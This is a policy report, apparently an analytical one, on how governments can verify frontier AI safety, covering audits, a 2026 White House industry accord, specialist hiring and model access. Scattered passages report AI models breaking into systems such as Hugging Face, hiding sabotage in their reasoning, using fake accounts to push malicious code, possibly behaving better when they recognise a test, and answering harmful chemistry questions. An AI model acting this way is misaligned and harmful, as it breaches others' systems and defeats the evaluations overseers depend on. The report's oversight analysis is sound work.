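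The industry has been warmer towards audits than towards regulators. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of the leading developers, described in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) how outside assessment could confirm or supplement a company's own tests "where appropriate". OpenAI went further in a 2026 blueprint for federal law that included third-party audits. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objected that the blueprint listed obligations that really formed a sequence, and that the most important ones, including the audits, relied on prerequisites it did not state.

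One such prerequisite is a standard to audit against. Accountants have detailed rules on how a company must value its stock, but an AI auditor often has only the developer's own safety policy, and the developer can comply fully with a weak policy. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that it is "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what the assessors intend, and that experts don't agree on the key risks.

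Outside verification also needs a supply of auditors. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argued that no institution, public or private, had evaluated frontier models at scale. That slightly understates the work of AISI, which had tested more than 30 models by late 2025, but nobody has evaluated every major release. Independent researchers who might fill the gap also face legal risk. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* observed that people who look for flaws in general-purpose AI mostly lack the legal protections, reporting channels and cash rewards available to those who look for flaws in ordinary software.

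### The White House accord

The Trump administration chose self-regulation. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with OpenAI's president and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The signing followed the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73% of respondents feared that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

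Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described four layers of checks that each company should have:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from breaking into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and problems get fixed
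- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company acts on them

This is a sensible structure, and banks use something similar. But the companies had already taken or promised some of the steps, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The accord allows for turning the steps into law "over time", but for now it creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding" and said of the companies, "They're really going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

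Rival AI companies have some reason to watch each other, because one company's disaster could bring regulation on all of them. But they compete to release models first, and a company that suspects a rival of cutting corners may do the same. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press he was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing".

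The government was slow to set up its own monitoring. Trump said he was considering a board of about ten people to oversee the companies. In early November, ABC News reported that his administration had not said how it would monitor the pact. On 3 December the companies met the Super Intelligence Force, the administration's AI task force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The White House then published the first deadlines.

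Each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December 2026. It is to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. It will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

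The auditor may therefore arrive a month before there are any minimum standards to audit against. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, also noted that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet the year-end deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, even if no audit had been done. The White House has not announced a penalty for missing a deadline.

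Duball also relayed a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff warnings about cybersecurity months before its models broke into Hugging Face. This gives some support to the idea behind the accord, because staff saw the problem well before outsiders could have. The accord's board committee is meant to let employees take such warnings above the managers who want to ship the product, but this helps only if directors are willing to side with the staff.

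### Money, dismissal and liability

The designs differ less in the skills they need than in whom the verifier has to please.

| | Licensed private regulator | Auditor without special rules | Self-regulation under the accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | The developer | Usually the developer | The developer |
| Who chooses the verifier? | The developer, from a licensed list | Usually the developer | The developer |
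| Who can dismiss it? | The developer can switch; the government can revoke the licence | Usually the developer | The developer |
| Who is liable for harm? | Depends on the law; certification may protect the developer | The developer, and possibly a careless auditor | The developer, under existing law |

In all three, the developer pays the verifier, which gives the verifier a reason to be lenient. Suppose a verifier earns $2 million a year from one developer and hopes to keep the contract for five more years. An honest but unfavorable report that lost the client would cost the verifier $10 million. If the government rechecked one audit in five and always caught a false one, the fine would have to exceed $50 million to make lying unprofitable, and a fine that size would bankrupt most small firms. If a public body assigned the verifiers instead, an honest report would not lose them any business,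 and a much smaller fine would be enough.

Professional auditors have been among the first to say that the accord needs rules for assessors. Avani Desai, who runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI assurance, complained in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what counts as independence or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a developer's controls, then agree to a narrow assessment of them and issue a favourable report. Another auditor argued in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that rules would also protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Both would profit from a market that required qualifications their firms already hold, but they are right that auditors have an incentive to be lenient. Desai points to decades of standards in financial auditing. Those decades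 include the collapse of Enron, an energy company that had also paid its auditor large consulting fees. Congress responded in 2002 by creating a public board to inspect auditors.

Liability can make a developer want a strict verifier, because a company that expects to pay for any damage has reason to find problems early. American law on liability for harm from AI is unsettled. OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in, under a California law on unauthorised access to computers, and Anthropic told investors in its share prospectus that it was unclear which laws might apply to harm from chatbots. A certificate that protects a developer in court, as California's bill proposed, would encourage more developers to get checked. It would also make lenient verifiers more attractive to them, because a lenient verifier's certificate would give the same protection as a strict one's.

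### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested the effect of changing who chooses and pays auditors (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). Gujarat, India, required highly polluting factories to hire a private auditor each year to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

The researchers worked with the regulator on 473 factories for two years and left about half of them, chosen at random, under the old rules. For the others, they changed several things at once. They assigned auditors to factories at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent technical staff returned to a sample of the factories to repeat the auditors' measurements. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how accurate they had been.

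Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particles in the air, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report a reading as legal when it was not. Some auditing firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and were more honest at the factories that had not hired them, so the improvement did not come from the new rules attracting better auditors.

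The factories also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. That reduction is modest compared with the differences between factories, and most of it came from the worst polluters.

The Gujarat study is the best evidence on how to organise a market for verifiers, and the accord's external audits share all three features of the version that failed (the company chooses the auditor, the company pays the auditor and nobody rechecks the work). The study doesn't show how much each change contributed, because the researchers made most of them together. Nor does it show that the same package would work for AI. The technical staff in Gujarat could put the same instrument in the same chimney and expect a similar reading, but two competent teams testing one AI model can get very different results because one built a better scaffold. Honest reports also mattered in Gujarat because the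 regulator could punish factories for serious violations, and even close them.

Random assignment would be awkward because only a handful of AI verifiers are qualified, and some of them know cybersecurity but not biology. A central fund would be easier. Developers could pay a levy in proportion to their spending on computing power, and a public body could use the money to appoint a suitable verifier for each model. That would deal with most of the conflict of interest while letting the private sector do the work.

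### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, has long let manufacturers' employees do part of its certification work. From 2009, a special unit of Boeing employees checked the company's designs on the FAA's behalf. The FAA used this arrangement because Boeing had far more engineers than the agency could hire, a problem AI regulators now face.

In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. On both flights, a wrong reading from a single sensor caused software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had made MCAS considerably more powerful during development.

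An international panel of aviation authorities, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, reported in October 2019 that FAA officials had not known enough about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate. Roughly 45 FAA staff were overseeing a Boeing unit of about 1,500 people. The House transportation committee reported in September 2020 that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator in 2012 had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and had considered the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react in about four seconds. Some of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency.

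The committee also cited a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of these employees said they had perceived possible undue pressure. They were checking their own employer's work while it was racing to compete with Airbus. The FAA was also at fault, because its managers had sometimes overruled their own specialists and sided with Boeing.

Congress kept delegation but tightened it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA now has to approve the people Boeing picks for the unit, and gives them an FAA adviser. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about their designs, and face fines for interfering with employees who do the FAA's work. The FAA cannot delegate checks on critical design features until it has validated the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will behave, such as how fast a pilot will react.

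Delegation can work. Manufacturers' employees were doing much of the certification in the more than nine years before the first crash, and in that time one passenger was killed in an accident on an American airline. Delegation worked for parts whose behaviour the FAA already understood but failed for a new one that the FAA had not examined closely, and frontier AI has far more new parts than familiar ones.

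The accord's internal teams are in a weaker position than Boeing's unit was even before the reforms. The FAA could take back the authority it had given Boeing, and after the crashes it did so for the final checks on each new 737 MAX. The AI companies' internal teams have no authority from a government agency that an agency could withdraw.

### What the government still has to know

A government that uses verifiers needs fewer specialists than one that does all the testing itself, but those specialists have to be just as skilled. Someone in government must write or approve the standard, decide which verifiers are competent, repeat some of their work and settle disputes when a developer rejects a finding. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* warned that enforcement is weak if the only people able to audit AI systems work for AI companies.

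To estimate the saving roughly, suppose verifiers carry out 50 audits a year and the government repeats one in five, the same share of readings that the Gujarat researchers checked. If each repeat takes three specialists four weeks, the ten repeats would take 120 weeks of work, or about three full-time staff. The government would need more than three, because no one person is expert in viruses, hacking and the inner workings of models. A team of 15 or 20 might be enough, compared with AISI's technical staff of more than 100, but a team that small would be badly weakened if two of its best people left.

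DualChem, published in October 2026, is an example of a test that government and a company developed together. Its 600 chemistry questions measure how much a model helps people with "dual-use" work, such as synthesising a compound, which can be put to good or harmful use. Scale AI, a company that builds tests and training data for AI, developed it with CAISI under a research agreement announced in February 2025. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the government chose chemistry and supplied knowledge of the risks, while Scale supplied the capacity to build the test. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level training checked them.

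Scale ran the test on about 30 frontier models. They typically got about half the answers right, and the best scored roughly 67%. More worryingly, models often identified a possible harmful use for a question and answered it anyway. The researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

The government benefited from this arrangement because it got a private set of questions that might have taken it much longer to build alone. But an official cannot judge from a score of 67% how much danger a model poses. To assess that, CAISI would need trials with novices and laboratory checks, like AISI's. Outsiders also cannot check private questions, so they have to trust that Scale and CAISI chose them well.

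Scale also has a commercial connection to Meta, an accord signatory whose models such tests might judge. Meta bought a 49% stake in Scale in 2025. There is no sign that this affected DualChem. Still, if the government came to rely on Scale's tests to decide whether Meta could release a model, CAISI would need people able to rerun the tests and notice any problems.

Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, said the government had to analyse the results and make the policy decisions itself. He also offered to build similar tests in any other field that officials cared about. Choosing the next field would take some knowledge of what models will probably be able to do by the time the test is ready.

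## Can governments hire and keep AI specialists?

Governments need officials who can choose the next test or check an auditor's work. But most people who have trained or tested a frontier model work for a few companies, which pay far more than any government does.

### Staff, money and pay

In August 2025 AISI had about 250 staff, about 90 of them technical, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. CAISI is much smaller, with 20 to 30 full-time employees, most of them computer scientists, engineers and machine-learning specialists, according to Mahmood (2026) in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*. Mahmood was writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that is close to the Trump administration and wants CAISI to grow.

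The EU AI Office has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its safety unit, most with technical backgrounds. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, took these figures from a reply to the European Parliament by Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible. Stan counted slightly fewer people in the safety unit in August, 36, perhaps because some had left or because the Commission counted differently. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the safety and compliance units, which share most of the enforcement work, had 71 people between them.

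| | AISI | CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| All staff | About 250 (August 2025) | 20–30 (March 2026) | More than 140 (2026) |
| Technical staff | More than 100 (2026) | Most of the staff | Most of the safety unit's 40 or so |
| Budget | £66 million a year | $10 million a year | €46.5 million to start with |
| Pay | £65,000–£145,000 for most technical offers | Federal ceiling of $195,200 for most posts (2025) | $55,000–$120,000, lightly taxed (2025 adverts) |
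| Gaps and openings | Interim director in mid-2026 | No permanent director in November 2026 | About 40 contract posts planned for 2027 |

ABC News reported that CAISI's annual allocation is about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Mahmood estimates that CAISI had received $30 million in total since 2024, less than Canada ($36 million) or Singapore ($39 million) had committed to their institutes. The gap with Britain is likely to widen, because the UK government promised AISI an additional £120 million in October 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is nearly two years of AISI's existing funding.

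AI companies pay far more than the federal government. Mahmood put the median pay of a software engineer at an AI company above $500,000, which is over two and a half times the top of the pay scale for most federal employees. Meta has reportedly offered packages as high as $1.5 billion, but the largest offers go to a handful of famous researchers, so the median is a better guide to what it costs to hire a good evaluator.

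Budgets help explain why AISI has so many more specialists than CAISI. Low pay does not, because AISI's top salary of £145,000 was worth about $195,000 in October 2026, almost exactly the American ceiling. If CAISI paid 25 people at that ceiling, their salaries would take nearly $5 million, half its budget, before any spending on computing. At the companies' median, they would cost $12.5 million, more than its entire budget.

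Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, told Transformer that the AI Office's salaries would look good in almost any other sector. Its planned size is also modest. Adding 40 people to the two enforcement units would bring them to about 111. Axel Voss, another member, had argued for at least 200. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

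### What keeps specialists out

Governments pay by grade, which is based on what a job is worth compared with other jobs in the same organisation. This prevents favouritism and works well enough when outside employers pay similar amounts. But when the market price of one skill triples, the pay scale for the grade stays the same, and a manager can offer a candidate no more than the top of it.

Nationality rules reduce the number of candidates further. Most American federal jobs are open only to US citizens. Mahmood notes that most of the AI developers' staff are foreign nationals, so the rule excludes more than half of the people with the most relevant experience.

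The EU AI Office requires applicants to have EU citizenship, know two EU languages and pass a computer-based multiple-choice test, according to the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026). Officials also feel pressure to balance hiring among the EU's 27 nationalities, although András Baneth, a specialist in EU staffing, told the publication Transformer that this was more likely an unspoken political wish than a rule. Siddhi Pal of interface, a think tank, called the pool of European AI specialists "very small". Many of them prefer London, Paris or the United States to Brussels.

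AISI would take her, since it can hire almost any nationality for technical work and will sponsor a visa, although its non-technical staff must meet the usual civil service rules. Her difficulty would be security clearance. Vetting officers need a record they can check, and AISI tells applicants that the two lower levels of national security vetting usually require at least two years' recent residence in the UK. The highest level usually requires ten.

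The Canadian could therefore spend her first week testing a model's knowledge of viruses but be barred from the meeting where intelligence analysts explain which steps defeated real weapons programmes. Peter Wallich, a former AISI adviser, described this problem in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*. The problem weakens the case for classified testing, which depends on model specialists and weapons specialists working together.

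AI companies pay partly in stock, which also makes it harder for governments to hire their staff. An official who owns stock in a developer has a personal interest in whether its model passes an evaluation. In the United States it is a crime for officials to take part in a decision that affects their own finances, so a recruit must usually sell the shares or keep out of any matter that could change their value. Selling may be hard if the company is private, and anyone who resigns from the company loses the shares that have not yet vested. US law lets officials defer the tax on a sale the government requires, but not if they serve part-time as "special government employees".

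The rule is good because nobody should trust a safety test run by someone who owns shares in the developer. Staying out of particular decisions is a poor alternative to selling the shares, because the field is so small that a decision about one leading developer affects the others. An evaluator who could not work on any of them would have very little to do.

Recruitment is also slow, because each stage exists to prevent a repeat of some past abuse. Managers get approval for a post, advertise it, sift the applications, hold interviews and wait for vetting. At the AI Office this takes several months, and Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, told Transformer that candidates had taken other jobs while they waited. Applications for the office's lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the post was still empty the following autumn. By August 2026 the Commission had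 appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor. The office is also short of recruiters. In July 2026 the European Commission (2026) advertised for an administrative assistant whose key tasks might include supporting recruitment.

Some hiring panels cannot recognise technical specialists. A standard civil service panel scores all candidates on the same general behaviours, such as how well they communicate and work with others. Wallich thought that standardised panels and name-blind recruitment, though well meant, could make it harder to identify niche technical talent. Researchers' best evidence of their ability is often their published work, which has their names on it. American agencies have had a similar problem with human resources staff who use applicants' self-ratings to sift candidates for technical jobs. The Chance to Compete Act of December 2024 required agencies to test skills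 instead of relying on self-ratings alone.

Once specialists are hired, the British civil service rewards them for changing jobs. Officials seldom get automatic pay rises within a grade, so the usual way to earn more is to win an advertised job one grade up. That job may be in another department or consist mostly of managing people. Even the government's best tester of AI models' virology capabilities may therefore have to give up testing to earn more. The Institute for Government estimated in *Moving On* (2019) that excessive turnover cost the civil service up to £74 million a year in recruitment, training and lost productivity.

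### Remedies

The AI Security Institute (AISI) pays its highest-paid technical staff an allowance that almost doubles their base salary. According to its *Expression of Interest*, they get a base salary of £74,605 and a "technical allowance" of £70,395. AISI pays pension contributions only on the base salary. A researcher who moves from level 6 to level 7 keeps the same base salary and gets a larger allowance, so AISI can pay for deeper skill without making the person a manager. These jobs are outside the framework that sets pay for other digital specialists in government.

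American agencies have less room to raise pay. They can add a bonus of up to 25% of salary, or 50% with permission from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which runs federal hiring. But salary and bonuses together could not normally exceed $250,600 in 2025. A 25% bonus would bring someone on $195,200 to $244,000, so the larger bonus is almost useless for the people agencies would most want to give it to. OPM could approve "critical position pay" above the limit for particular AI jobs, but that would help CAISI only if Congress also gave it the money.

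Governments have found it easier to speed up hiring than to match industry pay. OPM lets agencies skip most of the rules for ranking applicants for technical AI jobs until 2028. AISI has piloted "Class Approvals", which speed up hiring but keep the interviews and oversight. It also uses coding tests and technical interviews, and does not require answers in the civil service's rigid format. Mahmood says the American shortcut does not attract anyone who was not already willing to apply, and the same is true of AISI's changes.

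Fixed terms suit people who would work in government for a few years but not for a whole career, and they let an agency replace outdated skills. But if a recruit on a two-year term needs six months to get clearance and learn how the department works, a quarter of the term is lost. The AI Office's new posts start with a one-year contract, which the Commission can extend to six years in total. The Commission can also postpone or stop the recruitment if its 2027 budget falls short. That is a lot of uncertainty for someone who would also have to move to Brussels and take a lower salary.

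A specialist on secondment keeps a job to return to. The US Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets agencies borrow staff from universities, non-profits and federally funded research centres, and share the cost with those employers. It does not cover companies, where most of the relevant people work. The Defense Department has had a separate exchange with the private sector since 2017, and Mahmood wants Congress to extend it to AI jobs across the government.

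Staff on loan from an AI company should not judge that company's models or a competitor's, because they have a conflict of interest. They could still safely build testing software or teach officials how developers train models. Universities and non-profits can lend people who have fewer conflicts but who may know less about the newest systems.

Parliament went further for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research. A 2022 act put it outside the civil service and let it set its own pay. It hires its programme directors, who choose what to fund, for terms of a few years. Parliament also exempted it from the usual procurement rules and the Freedom of Information Act, and barred ministers from dissolving it for its first ten years.

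A testing body could use most of these freedoms, especially on pay and hiring. The long guarantee would also help, because people could come and go without wondering whether the institution will survive. The exemption from freedom of information would be a mistake. A testing body may influence whether a company can sell its product, so the public has a stronger claim to see how it deals with that company than to see how ARIA hands out grants.

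Reserve lists are for emergencies, when even a fast recruitment round is too slow. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Building AI Surge Capacity* sets out seven plausible crises, including AI-enabled attacks on infrastructure and the misuse of a model to design a biological agent. It finds that the federal government has some capable teams, but they are small and overextended, and most of the expertise is elsewhere. The institute's main proposal is a National AI Reserve Corps of outside experts who already have clearance. It also recommends contracts that agencies can activate immediately, an inventory of the specialists agencies already employ, and better recruiters.

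Mahmood's version, a "Tech Force Reserve", would use an existing rule that lets special government employees work up to 130 days a year without leaving their companies. He suggests $100 million for the Defense Department to try it. Both schemes depend on settling clearance and conflicts of interest before the emergency, because these take the most time. Both are also weaker if a developer's own model causes the crisis, because the people who know the model best work for that developer, which will need them too. A reserve drawn partly from universities and research centres would be less exposed to this problem, but would probably be smaller.

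### The record

The Incubator for AI, a British government team that builds AI tools for public services, spent only £5 million of its £12 million budget for 2024–25 because of recruitment delays. An underspend of that size can hurt a team in the next budget negotiations, since the Treasury may reasonably ask why it needs more money.

In 2025 Keir Starmer's government also promised that one in ten civil servants would work in a digital or technology role by 2030. In a letter published by the UK Parliament, the government told a committee that it would track the share. In a service of around half a million people, 10% is about 50,000, while AISI's technical staff make up roughly 0.02% of the service. Ministers could meet the target by hiring web developers and data managers, without adding anyone who can evaluate a frontier model.

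Training may do more for the officials who read AISI's findings. Wallich and a colleague developed a course on advanced AI that has reached more than 400 civil servants. It might help a policy official to ask, before summarising a test result for a minister, whether the model recognised that it was being tested, though it will not qualify officials to run the tests themselves.

The American record is more erratic. President Biden's order of October 2023 began a hiring drive for AI specialists, and a year later the White House counted more than 250 recruits across the federal government. In January 2025 President Trump froze most federal hiring. The following month his administration began dismissing large numbers of probationary employees, a group that includes recent recruits and has weaker job protection. In March it closed 18F, a team of technologists who had helped other agencies build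 software.

By December the administration was recruiting technologists again. OPM announced the US Tech Force, which places cohorts of 1,000 fellows in agencies for one or two years. The program received over 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month, which suggests that the cuts had not deterred everyone. But expressing interest takes little effort, and it is unclear how many of these people could evaluate a frontier model. OPM planned teams of 30 to 40 people in most large agencies, each of which would be bigger than CAISI.

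The testing bodies have had trouble keeping their leaders. Nitarshan Rajkumar, once the technology department's only frontier researcher, left the civil service in August 2024 after two years, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024). AISI's careers page now lists Geoffrey Irving as a former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as a former research director. In mid-2026 AISI had an interim director, Adam Beaumont, previously chief AI officer at GCHQ. The institute also needed a new chief technology officer after Jade Leung became vice-chair in September.

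CAISI's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025. A later director served only days in April 2026, and the replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been acting director since then. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to a report relayed by Reuters. They make up at least a tenth of its staff of 20 to 30. AISI's losses probably hurt the affected teams just as much, but it had many more researchers who could continue the work.

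Governments also hire specialists from one another, which doesn't increase the total number working for governments. Friederike Grosse-Holz left AISI for the AI Office's safety unit, and in 2025 at least two people moved from the AI Office to AISI.

### When expertise is worth acquiring

Even a recruit who understands AI has to learn skills that are useful mainly in government, such as how to turn a test result into advice or build a case that will survive in court against a developer. In *Slackers and Zealots* (2007), the political scientists Sean Gailmard and John Patty asked when officials would choose to acquire such expertise. In their model, a legislature repeatedly decides how much discretion to give officials, and the officials decide whether to learn and whether to stay.

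Some of the officials care about policy and others care only about pay and effort. Gailmard and Patty call them zealots and slackers. Discretion motivates only the zealots, because a slacker gains nothing from choosing a better policy. Even a zealot will learn only if the job is likely to last and the knowledge is likely to affect a decision. In a simplified form, an official invests in expertise when

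cost of learning < expected years in the job × chance of shaping policy × yearly value of better policy to the official

Suppose learning takes an official 6 units of effort. Better policy is worth 2 units a year to her, and she has a 50% chance of shaping it, so she expects to gain 1 unit a year. If she has a 10% chance of losing her job at the end of each year, she can expect to stay for ten years. Her expected benefit is then 10 units, which is more than the effort, so she learns. If the chance of losing her job is 50%, she can expect to stay for two years and gain 2 units, so she doesn't. Even complete control over policy would raise that gain only to 4 units. If she has no chance of shaping policy, the benefit is zero however long she stays.

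The American cuts of 2025 are close to the second case. They removed the people who had just joined and gave later recruits reason to expect a shorter stay. Under the model, those recruits would learn skills they can use elsewhere and neglect those that only the government needs. A two-year Tech Force term encourages the same behaviour by design. In June 2026 the House science committee approved a bill to establish CAISI in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). If Congress passed it, specialists could expect their work to last longer, but the bill would not oblige anyone to act on their findings.

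The AI Office's staff have more say over what happens to a model than AISI's do, because the Commission can fine a developer. But the office's new contract staff can stay for at most six years, and a case could run for ten under the draft procedural rules. An official who spends two years mastering a developer's safety records may be gone before the Commission decides on the fine.

AISI fits the model less well. It has had no statutory basis, so its staff could not be sure it would survive a change of government, yet it recruited more AI specialists than the other two. This may be because its recruits had already acquired their expertise at companies and universities. Gailmard and Patty also assumed that expertise was valuable only in the official's current job, whereas specialists who learn more about frontier models become more valuable to employers outside government.

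For such a person, the main cost is the salary she gives up each year. Someone who could earn $500,000 at a company gives up about $305,000 a year by taking AISI's top salary. A secure career does little to offset this because the loss recurs every year she stays, so she has to keep believing that the work is worth it. AISI's adverts stress early access to models, plenty of computing power and "direct lines to No. 10", which, according to the model, is the right way to recruit her. Relying on these attractions also means that AISI could lose its best people quickly if the prime minister stopped paying attention.

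These cases do not show how much each factor matters, because AISI also had more money than CAISI and looser nationality rules than the AI Office. Either advantage could explain much of its success.

Gailmard and Patty found that if officials learn and stay because they can influence policy, the experts who remain will be those with strong views about it. That makes it hard to sustain the "neutral competence" that Northcote and Trevelyan's successors admired. People who give up $305,000 a year to test AI for dangers are likely to think that AI is dangerous. They may be right, and their tests may be scrupulous, but a sceptical minister or a developer with a model to sell can easily accuse them of bias. Governments could bring in some specialists with less conviction by paying more or by hiring from a wider range of backgrounds, including people who think the risks are overstated.

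## Can governments get access to models and company information?

A testing body needs access to models as well as good specialists. The developer owns the model, runs it on computers it controls and keeps the records of how it behaved in training. Access can range from a £20 subscription to a desk in the developer's office, so two governments that both have access may know very different amounts about a model.

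### Five levels of access

Suppose testers want to know whether a new model could break into a hospital's network. If they have only the public product, they can open an account and try without anyone's permission, and they see roughly what an ordinary attacker would see. But they can't start until the model is on sale, its filters will block many of their requests, and the company may close their account.

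If testers find that an early version of a model can break into a hospital's network, the developer can strengthen the safeguards and the hospital can repair its software before the release. AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities through this kind of testing, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. But the developer may still be training the model, so the public may get a more capable version than the one tested.

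If the developer also removes the safeguards, testers can measure the model's ability directly. This matters even when the finished product will have excellent filters, because someone who stole a copy of the model could remove them.

The next level of access covers a model's reasoning and internal activity. Many models write out their reasoning before they respond, but developers often hide this text from customers or show only a summary. AISI needed it for its sabotage tests, where Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning often mentioned sabotage that did not show in its visible work. Testers can also study a model's internal activity, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Researchers can sometimes find a pattern that appears when a model treats a situation as a test, suppress that pattern and see whether the model behaves worse.

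Access of this kind might help settle a disagreement between AISI and Anthropic. During an AISI evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both organisations found it the most aggressive model tested but disagreed about why newer models behaved better. The newer models could have been better trained, or they could have recognised that they were being evaluated. Either explanation would account for good behaviour in a test, but the two predict different behaviour outside it.

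Finally, testers can ask for the developer's own records: training logs, internal test results, incident reports and surveys of staff. These are often the only evidence about models that a company uses internally and never releases. They also let outsiders check the company's reasoning. In May 2026 METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risks from AI that automates AI research, and found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other weaknesses, METR criticized the sample size and question framing of a survey of how staff used the model, flaws that testing the model would not have revealed. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists what Anthropic had shared privately, including the survey questions, an internal review of the report and some monitoring results.

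A government with no access to closed models can still download an open one and study everything except the developer's records, but open models lag behind the newest closed ones. The AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the recent open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber task models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. If that rate holds, a government that learned only from open models would be preparing for attacks roughly 35% to 55% as long as those the newest closed models could carry out.

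### Britain's negotiations in autumn 2026

British and American testers get nearly all their access by agreement. At a summit in Britain in November 2023, leading developers agreed that governments could test their models before release. In August 2024, CAISI signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that promised it access to major new models before and after release. AISI has a memorandum with Google DeepMind on joint research. These documents record both sides' intentions, and a testing body could not go to court if a developer changed its mind. The EU AI Office, by contrast, can demand documents by law.

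In September 2026 Anthropic did not give AISI its new Mythos 5.1 model. Kelly reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026) that this was the first time the company had left the institute out of pre-release testing. Anthropic had announced that the model was available only to "a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the US government to widen access. Ruberry reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) that some people in Britain feared Washington would become the only reviewer of frontier models.

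On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) called the launches the second blow to AISI in a month. Two days later Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior American official gave the reason as "Because they're American companies", and said the White House wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models.

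That is a reasonable aim, but Britain has systems to secure too. Two British pilot programmes that used frontier AI to look for weaknesses in government software found and dealt with 1,352 across 18 departments. If Britain receives each new model weeks after the United States, it starts this work weeks later. The request also fitted a pattern. In June the administration had used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, and by July it was deciding which companies could have new ones (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*).

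British ministers and officials spent the following weeks lobbying the companies and the US government, including at the United Nations in New York and at a gathering of AI developers that the King hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request and that American developers could again share models with AISI before release. Reuters, whose story ran in the Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), received no immediate reply from Trump's representatives or the two companies.

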